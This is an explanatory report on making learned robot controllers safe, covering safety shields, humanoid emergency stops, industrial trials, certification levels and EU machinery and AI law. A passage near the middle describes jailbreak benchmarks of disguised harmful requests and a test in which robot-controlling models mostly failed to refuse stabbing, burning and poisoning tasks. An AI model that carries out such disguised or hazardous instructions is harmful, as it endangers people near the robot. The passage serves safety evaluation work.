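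Römer and colleagues also compared the shield with a barrier-function filter on the sorting task. Runs with the shield succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the barrier function. The barrier function often pushed the arm sideways into positions that were not in the demonstrations, and the policy had not learned how to continue from there. The shield only slows the arm along its planned path. The policy also received no speed measurements, so slowing or stopping the arm did not give it unfamiliar inputs. Steering around people, as the warehouse robots did, may therefore work better with a controller that can plan from any position than with one that imitates demonstrations.

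In simulation, average success on three tasks fell from 91 per cent with the usual controller to 70 per cent with the new planner, even with the shield switched off. Switching the shield on made little further difference. Most of the loss came from the hardest task, where success fell from 74 to 34 per cent, probably because of small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles.

Other teams have built safety layers that find obstacles from camera images. *VLSA* (2025) uses a second AI model to identify possible obstacles and a depth measurement to locate them. A filter then changes the arm's motion only if that motion would break a constraint. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) instead uses the controller's internal attention to distinguish the target from the obstacles, and reports collision rates up to 43 per cent lower than with earlier filters.

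Several of these teams used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with added obstacles. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) presents a method that corrects a whole planned sequence while the model is still generating it. The method avoided collisions in 82.8 per cent of runs. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that protects the entire arm and any object it holds. The filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and the team also demonstrated it on a real arm with people interfering.

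This is a large improvement, but about 9% of runs still ended in a collision. *VLSA* describes its guarantees as mathematically proven, but they depend on correct measurements, as do those of 3Laws' Supervisor. SARA shield's guarantee holds only if the separate tracking system that supplies its measurements is reliable.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof needs a maximum speed for every part of the human body. The 2022 version of the shield assumed 2 m/s and the 2024 version 1.6 m/s, though both papers cite the same standard. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the standard uses 1.6 m/s for a walking person but 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. The 2024 figure therefore seems too low for hands, which are the parts most likely to be near the robot. If the robot arm takes half a second to stop, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm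 farther in that time than the 2024 version assumes. A person who trips or snatches something could probably exceed both speeds.

Designers can also assume a lower human speed to make a small workspace usable. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed 0.8 m/s because of the size of its workspace. Halving the assumed speed halves the person's share of the required distance, but it doesn't change how fast people actually move.

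The version that permits contact also assumes that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. If an arm moves at 0.4 m/s and a hand comes towards it at 1.6 m/s, they meet at 2 m/s. The impact then has 25 times the energy it would have if the hand were still, so the arm could cause an injury even while within its limit.

The tracking system must also measure every part of every person nearby, with a known maximum error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used motion capture, which is practical in a laboratory. They say laser scanners or depth cameras would also work, but a person's body can hide a hand from a camera. If the system doesn't report that the hand is missing, the shield will calculate safe motions without accounting for that hand.

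Braking has to be predictable too. In the earlier example, a heavy load that lengthened braking from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds would add 0.42 m to the required distance. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that load, heat, wear and dirty sensors all change the numbers in the formula. In its example, a robot needs 1.90 m under nominal conditions, but about 2.86 m with conservative values for actual conditions. A robot that stopped at 2 m would appear to have 10 cm to spare, but would be 86 cm too close by the conservative calculation.

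The shield also relies on assumptions in its settings. According to the software's documentation, TUMcps' *SARA shield*, the user enters the shape of the tool and every fixed object that could trap someone, such as tables and walls. If somebody parks a heavy trolley beside the arm and nobody adds it to the settings, the shield may treat a hand in front of the trolley as free to move. With an edged tool, it would then allow nearly 19 times the energy permitted for a clamped hand. A similar error could occur if a vision-language-action model picked up a knife while the tool setting was "blunt". Such settings are harder to keep correct when a controller can attempt more varied tasks.

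### Use in factories

No production line appears to use SARA shield. The developers' papers describe simulations and laboratory tests. The software page offers settings for eight robot models but does not name a factory. Thumm and colleagues call the method certifiable but do not report a certificate.

Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* describes a commercial system from Veo Robotics that monitored the distance between people and standard industrial robots. Like the shield, the system treated a moving robot as dangerous and a stationary one as safe, but the article does not describe learned control of the arm.

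Certification matters more for this kind of shield than for a filter on a warehouse robot, which can have a certified scanner as a backup. A conventional scanner would have to keep people more than a metre away, so an arm that works 20 cm from someone's hands would never move. A factory would therefore have to rely on the shield itself, including its tracking system, computer and brakes.

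## Humanoid robots in factories

SARA shield can always fall back on one safe state, a stopped arm. Brakes in the joints typically hold an industrial arm in place even when its power fails. A humanoid robot standing on two legs has no equivalent safe state, because its motors have to correct its balance continuously. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors makes the robot fall.

### Why cutting the power is dangerous

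Suppose a humanoid weighs 65 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor. Without power, it behaves roughly like a stick balanced on one end. A lean of x₀ grows to

x(t) = x₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(l/g)

where l is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For this robot, τ is about 0.3 seconds. If the centre of mass is 2 cm in front of the ankle when the power goes off, it is 27 cm in front one second later, and the robot is well on its way to the floor.

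If the robot's centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 450 J, roughly 900 times the energy that SARA shield allows for a blunt tool striking a hand. Only part of that energy would go into a person under the robot, but even a small part could cause a serious injury.

Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, carries plastic boxes (totes) in warehouses and factories. Its third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. This created a new hazard because, as Agility's *Built for the Real World* acknowledges, the robot would fall if communication failed.

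Agility then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over.

### Stopping without falling

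A category 1 stop requires a working balance controller. If that controller is learned, the emergency stop depends on the component it is supposed to guard against. The chiller plants did not have this problem, because their rule-based controller could take over without relying on BCOOLER.

Engineers could write a separate, simpler controller that only brings the robot to its knees. The learned controller would then have to keep the robot in states from which the simpler one could still succeed. For a robot that stops without taking another step, part of this constraint is

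x + v√(l/g) ≤ f

Here x is how far the centre of mass is in front of the ankle, v is its forward speed, and f is the distance from ankle to toe. Robotics engineers call the left-hand side the capture point. If it lies beyond the toe, the robot must take a step to avoid falling.

With its centre of mass directly above the ankle and f = 12 cm, the robot in the example can stop without a step only below about 0.4 m/s. Above that speed it has to step, which requires free floor in front of it and enough grip. A patch of oil could reduce the grip enough to make both controllers fail.

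Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and widens its base, so it can then lose power safely. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) describes the newest model, Digit 5, dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. But if the robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect someone and one second to kneel, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m before it is down. The same person covered only 0.8 m while the robot arm in the earlier example came to rest.

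Speed limits are another option, but they can conflict with balance. Suppose someone bumps into the standing robot and sets its body moving at 0.8 m/s. The capture point jumps to 24 cm in front of the ankle, so the robot must step, and the point keeps moving away while the leg swings. If the step takes 0.3 seconds, the foot has to land about 45 cm ahead, averaging 1.5 m/s. A filter that limited every part of the robot to 0.25 m/s, the simple cap used for arms, would allow a step of only 7.5 cm in that time, and the robot would fall.

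A designer could exempt recovery steps from the speed limit, but then a leg might hit a bystander at 1.5 m/s. Limits on contact force, like those for the robot arm, are also harder to apply, because the contact pushes the robot off balance. The learned controller would have to yield to the person while staying upright.

Keeping people out of the robot's reach requires the least from the balance controller, because a fall then mostly damages the robot and whatever it is carrying. The enclosure has to be strong enough to contain a fall, and somebody still has to enter it safely to pick the robot up.

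### Digit and its enclosures

Agility says that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers because the robot's motion and stability present risks to employees. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported that, as of September, Agility was operating in nine customer facilities, including sites of the logistics company GXO, the bearing maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company, and that its robots had logged more than 65,000 hours.

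At GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts totes from mobile robots onto conveyors. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 of them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) describes a 2025 demonstration in which Digit moved 66 totes an hour. At that rate, 100,000 totes would take about 1,500 hours, so most of the 65,000 hours must have gone into other work, slower work or waiting.

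The 65,000 hours of operation are weak evidence of how safe the robot would be without its enclosure. Even if they had all passed without a dangerous failure, the calculation used for Yokkaichi would give an upper limit of about one dangerous failure per 22,000 hours. Agility's safety computer provides functions at performance level d, a functional safety grade that corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers normally support such a figure with component data and design analysis, because showing it from operation alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

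That grade also applies only to particular safety functions, not the whole robot. The safety computer may send the stop command very reliably, but the command will not keep Digit upright if the robot has already slipped.

Enclosures limit where the robots are useful. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told the reporter that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres. An enclosed robot also can't do jobs that bring it near people.

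Agility designed Digit 5 to work without barriers. The robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary, and it warns them with lights and sounds before it moves. The company calls this "cooperative safety", meaning sharing a space with people at a safe distance, which is a more modest goal than SARA shield's.

The change makes the detection of people part of the safety system, whereas a wall protects people without having to recognise them. The chipmaker NVIDIA says that Agility is integrating an NVIDIA computer and NVIDIA safety software into Digit's human detection. Unlike a laser scanner, such a system can fail to recognise a person. If people approach a robot 200 times a shift and the system misses one approach in a thousand, the robot will fail to react about once every five shifts, though not every miss would lead to a collision.

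Agility wants developers to measure how often such models fail, and to monitor them after deployment for drift and unanticipated conditions. Both would help, but the most useful figure would be how often the models fail to detect people in real workplaces, which Agility does not appear to have published. MoveTheNeedle.news still described Digit 5 as under development in November 2026, so the evidence from customers' sites probably comes almost entirely from robots behind barriers.

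### Figure's robots and the lawsuit

Figure, a Californian company, tested its second humanoid model at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In November 2025, Figure reported that the robot had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of running time over 11 months, and had contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Figure then retired the model.

This was a substantial trial of whether a humanoid can do a repetitive factory job. To judge the robot's safety, an outsider would also need to know how often it fell, how hard it could hit someone and how close people could get while it was moving.

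The same month, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California. According to CNBC, his complaint alleges that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one malfunctioned and cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in a steel refrigerator door. It also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan after presenting it to investors, and that it dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

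Figure denies the allegations. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit the claims in court. The case appears to have no public verdict as of December 2026.

Many industrial machines can fracture a skull, including an ordinary robot arm behind a fence. The allegation about force would therefore not set Figure's robots apart, even if it is correct. A humanoid that lifts heavy parts needs strong motors, so its safety depends on what limits its force when somebody is within reach. The allegation about the safety plan is at least as important as the one about force, because such a plan would normally set out those limits and how to test them.

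### What a 96 per cent success rate measures

Google DeepMind tested its models on a humanoid at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job, while the vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

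The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), but the result is hard to interpret because, as the article notes, Google disclosed neither the number of attempts nor the duration of the task. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent, whereas 2,400 successes in 2,500 attempts would almost certainly put it between 95 and 97 per cent.

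The meaning of the figure also depends on what counted as an attempt. If each attempt was a single bracket and a container holds ten, only about two thirds of the containers would be entirely correct, assuming independent errors. This is still a good result for a proof of concept on a working production line, but if every container had to be right, someone would need to check them.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model as an improvement in safety as well as in dexterity and reliability. The success rate can't support the safety claim, because it measures only whether the robot completes its task. A robot can drop a bracket in an empty enclosure without endangering anyone, or place every bracket correctly while swinging its elbow through the space where a worker's head might be. Separate safety measurements could include the number of falls, the share of approaching people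 that the robot detects, and the force of deliberate impacts on a measuring device.

A robot that succeeds at its task more often can pose a greater risk, because it will probably work longer hours in more places, with fewer people watching it closely.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including those that have two or four legs or balance on wheels. By this definition, a humanoid upper body on a stable wheeled base would fall outside the standard.

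The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control and robots that people ride or wear. It covers all significant hazards from intended use and from misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, except for some such as those of explosive atmospheres and of carrying molten metal or acids. A second part will cover integrating the robots into a particular application, where many decisions about barriers and distances would arise.

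Existing standards do not fully cover humanoid robots in factories. According to ISO's proposal for the new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around. A third standard covers service robots, but not in industrial settings.

ISS's *Robotics — Part 1*, a record from the Serbian standards institute, lists the standard as a working draft in June 2025. The German institute DIN gives January 2026 as the start of a project to adopt it in Europe. By mid-2026, ISO had sent a committee draft to its members for consultation. A public draft and further votes normally follow. Automation World reported in July 2025 that the work would take the usual three years and was expected to be finished within four, which suggests completion in 2028 or 2029.

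Until then, manufacturers base their safety cases on more general standards. Agility Robotics says it built Digit to comply with six, including standards on risk assessment, the reliability of safety controls and industrial robots. It also says that a test laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety regulator approved Digit on one customer's production line. That approval is better evidence than the company's own assessment, but it shows only that the robot was acceptable in that installation. Agility's deployed robots all have barriers.

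The general standards require engineers to identify hazards, reduce them and make the stop function reliable, but they give much less guidance on what a two-legged robot should do when it stops. Two manufacturers could follow the same standards, and one could make its robot kneel while the other keeps its robot standing still under power.

Agility is helping to write the new standard and a related American technical report. Its experience of robots falling when communication failed is useful to the committee. The company also has an interest in requirements that its own design can meet, although other experts have to agree to them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the key standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards.

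### Rules stated in words

Limits on speed or force control how a robot moves, but some hazards depend on what it is moving and where. For example, a robot that unpacks boxes should not put cleaning fluid on the food shelf, but it could do so slowly and gently while staying within every physical limit.

To obey a speed limit, a robot only has to measure its speed and compare it with the limit. To follow the rule about cleaning fluid, it has to recognise the bottle, know which shelf is for food and understand that an unlabelled spray bottle may also contain cleaning fluid. Engineers cannot turn this rule directly into a barrier function because it doesn't define a numerical measure of how close the robot is to breaking it.

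A vision model can help formalise part of a rule such as keeping cleaning fluid away from food. Once the model has labelled a bottle as cleaning fluid and marked out the food shelf, the rule becomes a constraint on the bottle's position, and a conventional filter can keep the bottle at least 10 cm from the shelf. However, the filter does not check the label, so if the model mistakes the cleaning fluid for lemonade, no constraint applies. A second model can check the label, but it may make the same mistake if it learned from similar images.

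Google DeepMind tests whether models understand such rules with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) introduced the first, which was built partly from images taken by robots and from hospital reports of injuries. Models had to judge whether actions were undesirable, and some also received a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The best combination, which used generated rules, agreed with human judgements 84.3 per cent of the time.

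A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, uses hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones to test whether someone can get a model to break its rules. 凤凰网科技 reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2.

This is a large improvement. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have an 86 per cent chance of getting past the older model and about a 5 per cent chance of getting past the newer one. With 100 attempts, the chance of getting past the newer model would rise to 39 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failed ones, and a trick that works once may well work again.

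The 99.5 per cent result is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. A robot could use Argon to screen its instructions, but the result does not show how Gemini Robotics 2.5 handles an instruction that gets through, or an ordinary instruction that the scene makes dangerous.

A test on real robots gave much worse results with other models. In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which it repeatedly asked three models controlling two-armed robots to carry out five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model refusing one task, as Popular AI reported in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026). If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused the task every time, while the other combinations of model and task produced two refusals in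 280 trials. In trials without a refusal, the robot may still have tried and failed to complete the task.

RoboHarm and ASIMOV-Jailbreak use different models, requests and scoring methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the RoboHarm result is a good reason not to rely on a model's refusal as the only barrier. In a factory, physical limits can enforce some rules about objects. If the cleaning fluid is in a locked cupboard outside the robot's enclosure, the robot cannot put it on the food shelf, whatever instructions it receives.

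## The EU Machinery Regulation and the certification of learned safety functions

Certification of industrial machines generally covers particular safety functions rather than the whole machine, as with Digit's safety computer. A safety function is one protective task, such as "stop the robot when somebody comes within 2.3 m", and its maker must show that it works with a stated reliability. A learned controller can therefore run a machine without its own certificate, as long as something else performs the safety functions. Certification becomes much harder when a learned component performs a safety function.

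### Failure rates and integrity levels

Most rules for safety electronics go back to an international standard called IEC 61508. *AI at work* (2021) names two standards derived from it that matter most for machines, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. IEC 62061 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and ISO 13849 grades them by performance level (PL), from a to e. The two scales roughly correspond:

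| SIL | PL | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures (frequently used functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, c | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | one per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | d | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | one per 1 to 10 million hours |
| 3 | e | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | one per 10 to 100 million hours |
| 4 | none | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | one per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

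The third column suits an interlock that may act once in several years, and the last column suits a scanner that stops a warehouse robot many times a day. SIL 1 starts at one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is also the lowest rate HSE allows anyone to claim for an ordinary control system.

Engineers choose the level from a risk assessment. It is higher if the injury could be severe, if people are often exposed to the hazard, or if they would be unlikely to get out of the way. The engineers then add up the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a scanner fails dangerously 0.10 times per million hours, the logic unit that reads it 0.05 times, and the circuit that applies the brakes 0.30 times. The stop function as a whole then fails dangerously 0.45 times per million hours, which is within the range for PL d. The design must also meet other rules in the standards, such as having a second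 channel that takes over if the first fails.

This sum covers only random faults, such as a worn relay. A programming mistake is a systematic fault, which recurs whenever the same conditions do, and parts catalogues list no failure rate for it. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) notes that the standards specify a maximum probability for random faults and special development methods to avoid systematic ones. For ordinary software, these methods include a written specification, reviews, tests, and a record that traces each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils.

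### Why a neural network fits badly

Developers train a network to detect people because nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera. The trained network consists of millions of numbers, all of which may contribute to every answer, so a reviewer cannot trace a requirement such as "detect crouching people" to specific lines of code.

The network's behaviour also depends on its training data. A late draft of the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) warns that adding more examples of common situations can steer a model away from rare but real ones. If a test set contains 10,000 people and ten of them are crouching, a network that misses only those ten still detects 99.9 per cent of the people.

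Failing to detect a person is a systematic fault, because the same image will produce the same mistake every time. Engineers cannot remove such faults one by one, as they would programming errors, so they measure how often the faults occur. It is not obvious how that rate fits into the standards, which set numerical targets for random faults but call for systematic ones to be avoided.

The target for PL d would be demanding if it were applied to missed people anyway. Suppose a robot meets people 20 times an hour. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 would miss somebody every 50 hours on average. To meet the target of no more than one miss per million hours, it could miss only one person in 20 million. By the calculation used for Yokkaichi, demonstrating that rate would take about 60 million encounters without a miss.

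A camera takes many pictures during each encounter with a person, which makes detection more reliable if the errors are independent. A network that misses a person in 1 per cent of pictures would then have a one in a million chance of missing the same person in three pictures. But if its training data included no yellow vests, it will probably miss a person wearing one in all three.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

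The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some older guides give 14 January because the first published version contained miscalculated dates, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains.

The Regulation extends the term "safety component" to software. It also sets three levels of scrutiny, which depend on whether a product appears in one of two lists:

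| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| First list: safety components, and systems built into machines, that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches"; also a few conventional products, such as vehicle servicing lifts | Always an outside body |
| Second list: includes devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise an outside body |
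| Unlisted products, including most robots | The manufacturer |

The outside body, called a notified body, must be independent of the product it assesses. When a learned system is built into a machine, the notified body examines only that system. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way of meeting the law.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the strictest rule covers a network that learned in the laboratory and no longer changes. Most learned person detectors are of this kind. Cristal Standards (2025), in an article from the certification company Intertek, argues that the rule does cover such networks, because their behaviour still comes from learning. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so it would benefit from this reading.

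The Regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, support both sides. In the text published by the Council of the EU, one recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only for certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour. Another recital lists data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment. A frozen network is at least dependent on data and opaque.

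The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could help settle the question, though it will not be legally binding. On 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the Regulation applies, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that four chapters of the Commission's guide had been published, but that the editorial group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions.

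The dispute over whether a frozen network is self-evolving may matter less for a learned person detector, because its manufacturer would probably need a notified body either way. The detector is still a device that detects people, and the manufacturer could assess it without one only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard for learned detectors appears to exist.

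The dispute could matter more for a humanoid whose learned balance controller carries out the emergency stop. The Regulation's definition of a safety component excludes parts the machine needs to function, and a humanoid cannot stand without its balance controller. But the rule on built-in systems covers any self-evolving system that ensures a safety function, so that rule could still apply if the controller counts as self-evolving.

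The Regulation also sets some requirements for control systems that resemble formal constraints. A self-evolving system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Engineers can write a movement space as coordinates and check every position against it. A "defined task" is easy to state for a robot that only moves totes, but much harder for one that follows written instructions.

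Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. A safety function could therefore learn during use only if the manufacturer has shown that the changes cannot be dangerous.

Self-evolving machines must also be able to record data on their safety software's decisions and keep it for a year. These records could supply the missing intervention counts for Yokkaichi and the chiller plants. However, they would not become public, because the Regulation requires them only so that manufacturers can prove compliance if an authority asks.

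One requirement relevant to the warehouse injuries is that manufacturers must reduce fatigue and stress, taking into account the principle of "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". This applies to the machine's design, so it may have little effect on a target that a warehouse manager sets later.

### How the AI Act now applies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that serve as safety components in products. Under the original plan, a manufacturer of a machine with such a system would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

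In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, and negotiators agreed on their final form in May 2026. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026. It moves machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few of the Act's provisions apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

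In its statement *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change and estimated that it would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. KAN, the German occupational safety commission, was less enthusiastic. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the machinery amendment as presented at short notice and contentious for a long time.

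The law is meant to keep the level of protection the same, so the savings should come from doing the work once instead of twice. Whether they do depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write. The Machinery Regulation could apply for about 18 months before those requirements take effect. During that time, a learned safety function may need assessment by a notified body, which will have few detailed rules to check it against.

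Under the amendments, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until the EU recognises standards for AI in machinery. But the AI Act standards are also late, and their delay was one reason for postponing that Act's high-risk rules. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on existing technical standards and take account of the current state of science and technology.

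The amendments also narrow the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the recitals, a system meant only to optimise performance or automate a task does not perform a safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. A learned controller that steers a fast robot could meet that test if nothing else would stop the robot. A reliable independent stop may therefore affect whether the controller counts as a safety component, as well as how safe it is.

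### Technical standards for AI and robots

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can provide the missing evidence. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

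The report combines these classes with usage levels, which describe how the AI affects safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but not making its decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions |
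| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough that it cannot affect it |

A simple model of a well-understood physical relationship might be in Class I, even if it was fitted to data. A deep network that recognises people would be in Class II at best, and at level A1 if it decides when to stop the robot. Engineers can use the classification to judge how much difficulty to expect, but it doesn't set a limit on how many people a detector may miss.

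Nemko Digital, part of a testing company, points out that TR 5469 is guidance and sets no mandatory requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to go further. ISO/IEC registered its first part, titled "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Without a finished specification, a manufacturer and its notified body must agree case by case on what evidence is enough.

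In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and the United States adopted the revision as R15.06-2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The revision incorporates limits on contact force from a separate document, adds cybersecurity requirements, and states more precisely how reliable each safety function must be. A learned component that performs one of these functions would have to be as reliable as the relay or scanner it replaces.

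The American R15.08 series for mobile robots addresses manufacturers in its first part (2020), companies that install the robots in its second (2023) and companies that use them in its third (2026). Users need their own duties because they control conditions that the manufacturer's calculation depends on. The warehouse robot described earlier needed a protective field of 2.3 m when travelling at 2 m/s and braking at 1 m/s². If a wet floor reduces its braking to 0.7 m/s², it needs almost 3.2 m. With the field still set to 2.3 m, the robot could hit someone even if the scanner works as certified. The Machinery Regulation deals mostly with manufacturers and sellers and leaves rules on protecting workers during use to the member states.

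### One robot with a scanner or a camera

Suppose a company builds a warehouse robot whose learned controller chooses its route and speed. The company can protect people with a conventional laser scanner, or with a camera and a neural network that recognises them.

With the scanner, the safety function consists of the scanner, a logic unit and the brakes, whose failure rates add up as in the earlier example. The learned controller isn't part of the safety function, so its failure rate isn't included and nobody has to certify it. The scanner's manufacturer can assess the scanner under existing harmonised standards, and the robot's manufacturer can assess the robot.

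The controller must not be able to defeat the stop. If it learns to drive at 2.5 m/s, the robot needs 3.5 m to stop, and the scanner's 2.3 m field is too short. The safety system therefore has to measure the speed itself and brake the robot if it exceeds 2 m/s. It also has to select the field, because a controller rewarded for fast deliveries might choose the shortest one. With these measures, the controller is at level D or C of TR 5469, and C seems more accurate because the controller can still affect how often the scanner has to act. The stop protects only against collisions, so it would not prevent the controller from cornering so fast that a load falls off.

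With the camera, the robot could drive quickly past shelves and pallets and slow down only for people. It might also detect someone leaning out above the plane that a scanner sweeps. But the neural network would then be part of the safety function, and the company would have to provide evidence about its failures to detect people. Using a certified computer would show only that the hardware runs the network correctly, not that the network recognises people reliably.

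Some certified systems use cameras or radar to detect people, but they generally measure whether something is in a given space rather than using a trained network to recognise a person. None of the learned detectors in the robot cases above has a published certificate as a safety function.

NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory as part of Halos, its safety programme for vehicles and robots. The American accreditation board ANAB has checked how the laboratory works and accredited it as an inspection body. The laboratory examines whether customers have integrated NVIDIA's technology into their products in line with requirements for functional safety, cybersecurity and AI. These inspections can reveal design errors early.

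An inspection does not certify a product or establish how many people a detector will miss in a particular warehouse, and it cannot replace a notified body where the Machinery Regulation requires one. The Regulation bars a notified body from assessing products it designs, manufactures or supplies, so NVIDIA could not fill that role for a safety component it had supplied. A buyer who sees a reference to Halos should ask which product the laboratory inspected, against which requirements, and whether anyone else has certified the safety function.

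### Retraining after certification

A certificate applies to the version the certifier examined. Critics object that this freezes a system that needs to change. In Negri's scenario, a robot's recognition became less accurate over three months because the lighting had changed. If approving a retrained version took six months, the robot would have to keep using the less accurate one during that time, and certification would make it less safe.

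The amended AI Act creates a similar incentive for products that remain under its direct rules. A manufacturer that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules begin to apply can keep selling it without meeting them, but a significant change to the design makes all the requirements apply.

Supporters of certification reply that a manufacturer can get the procedure for changes approved in advance. A plan might allow new training images but not a new camera or network design, and might require a fixed test before each release and a way to restore the previous version. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices. Similarly, under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

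That rule is in Article 43, which is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. But the Regulation itself defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover the intended evolution of a self-evolving machine. Planned retraining should therefore not count as a substantial modification. Retraining by the plant that uses the machine could count as one if the manufacturer had not planned for it and the result required new protective measures. The plant would then take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

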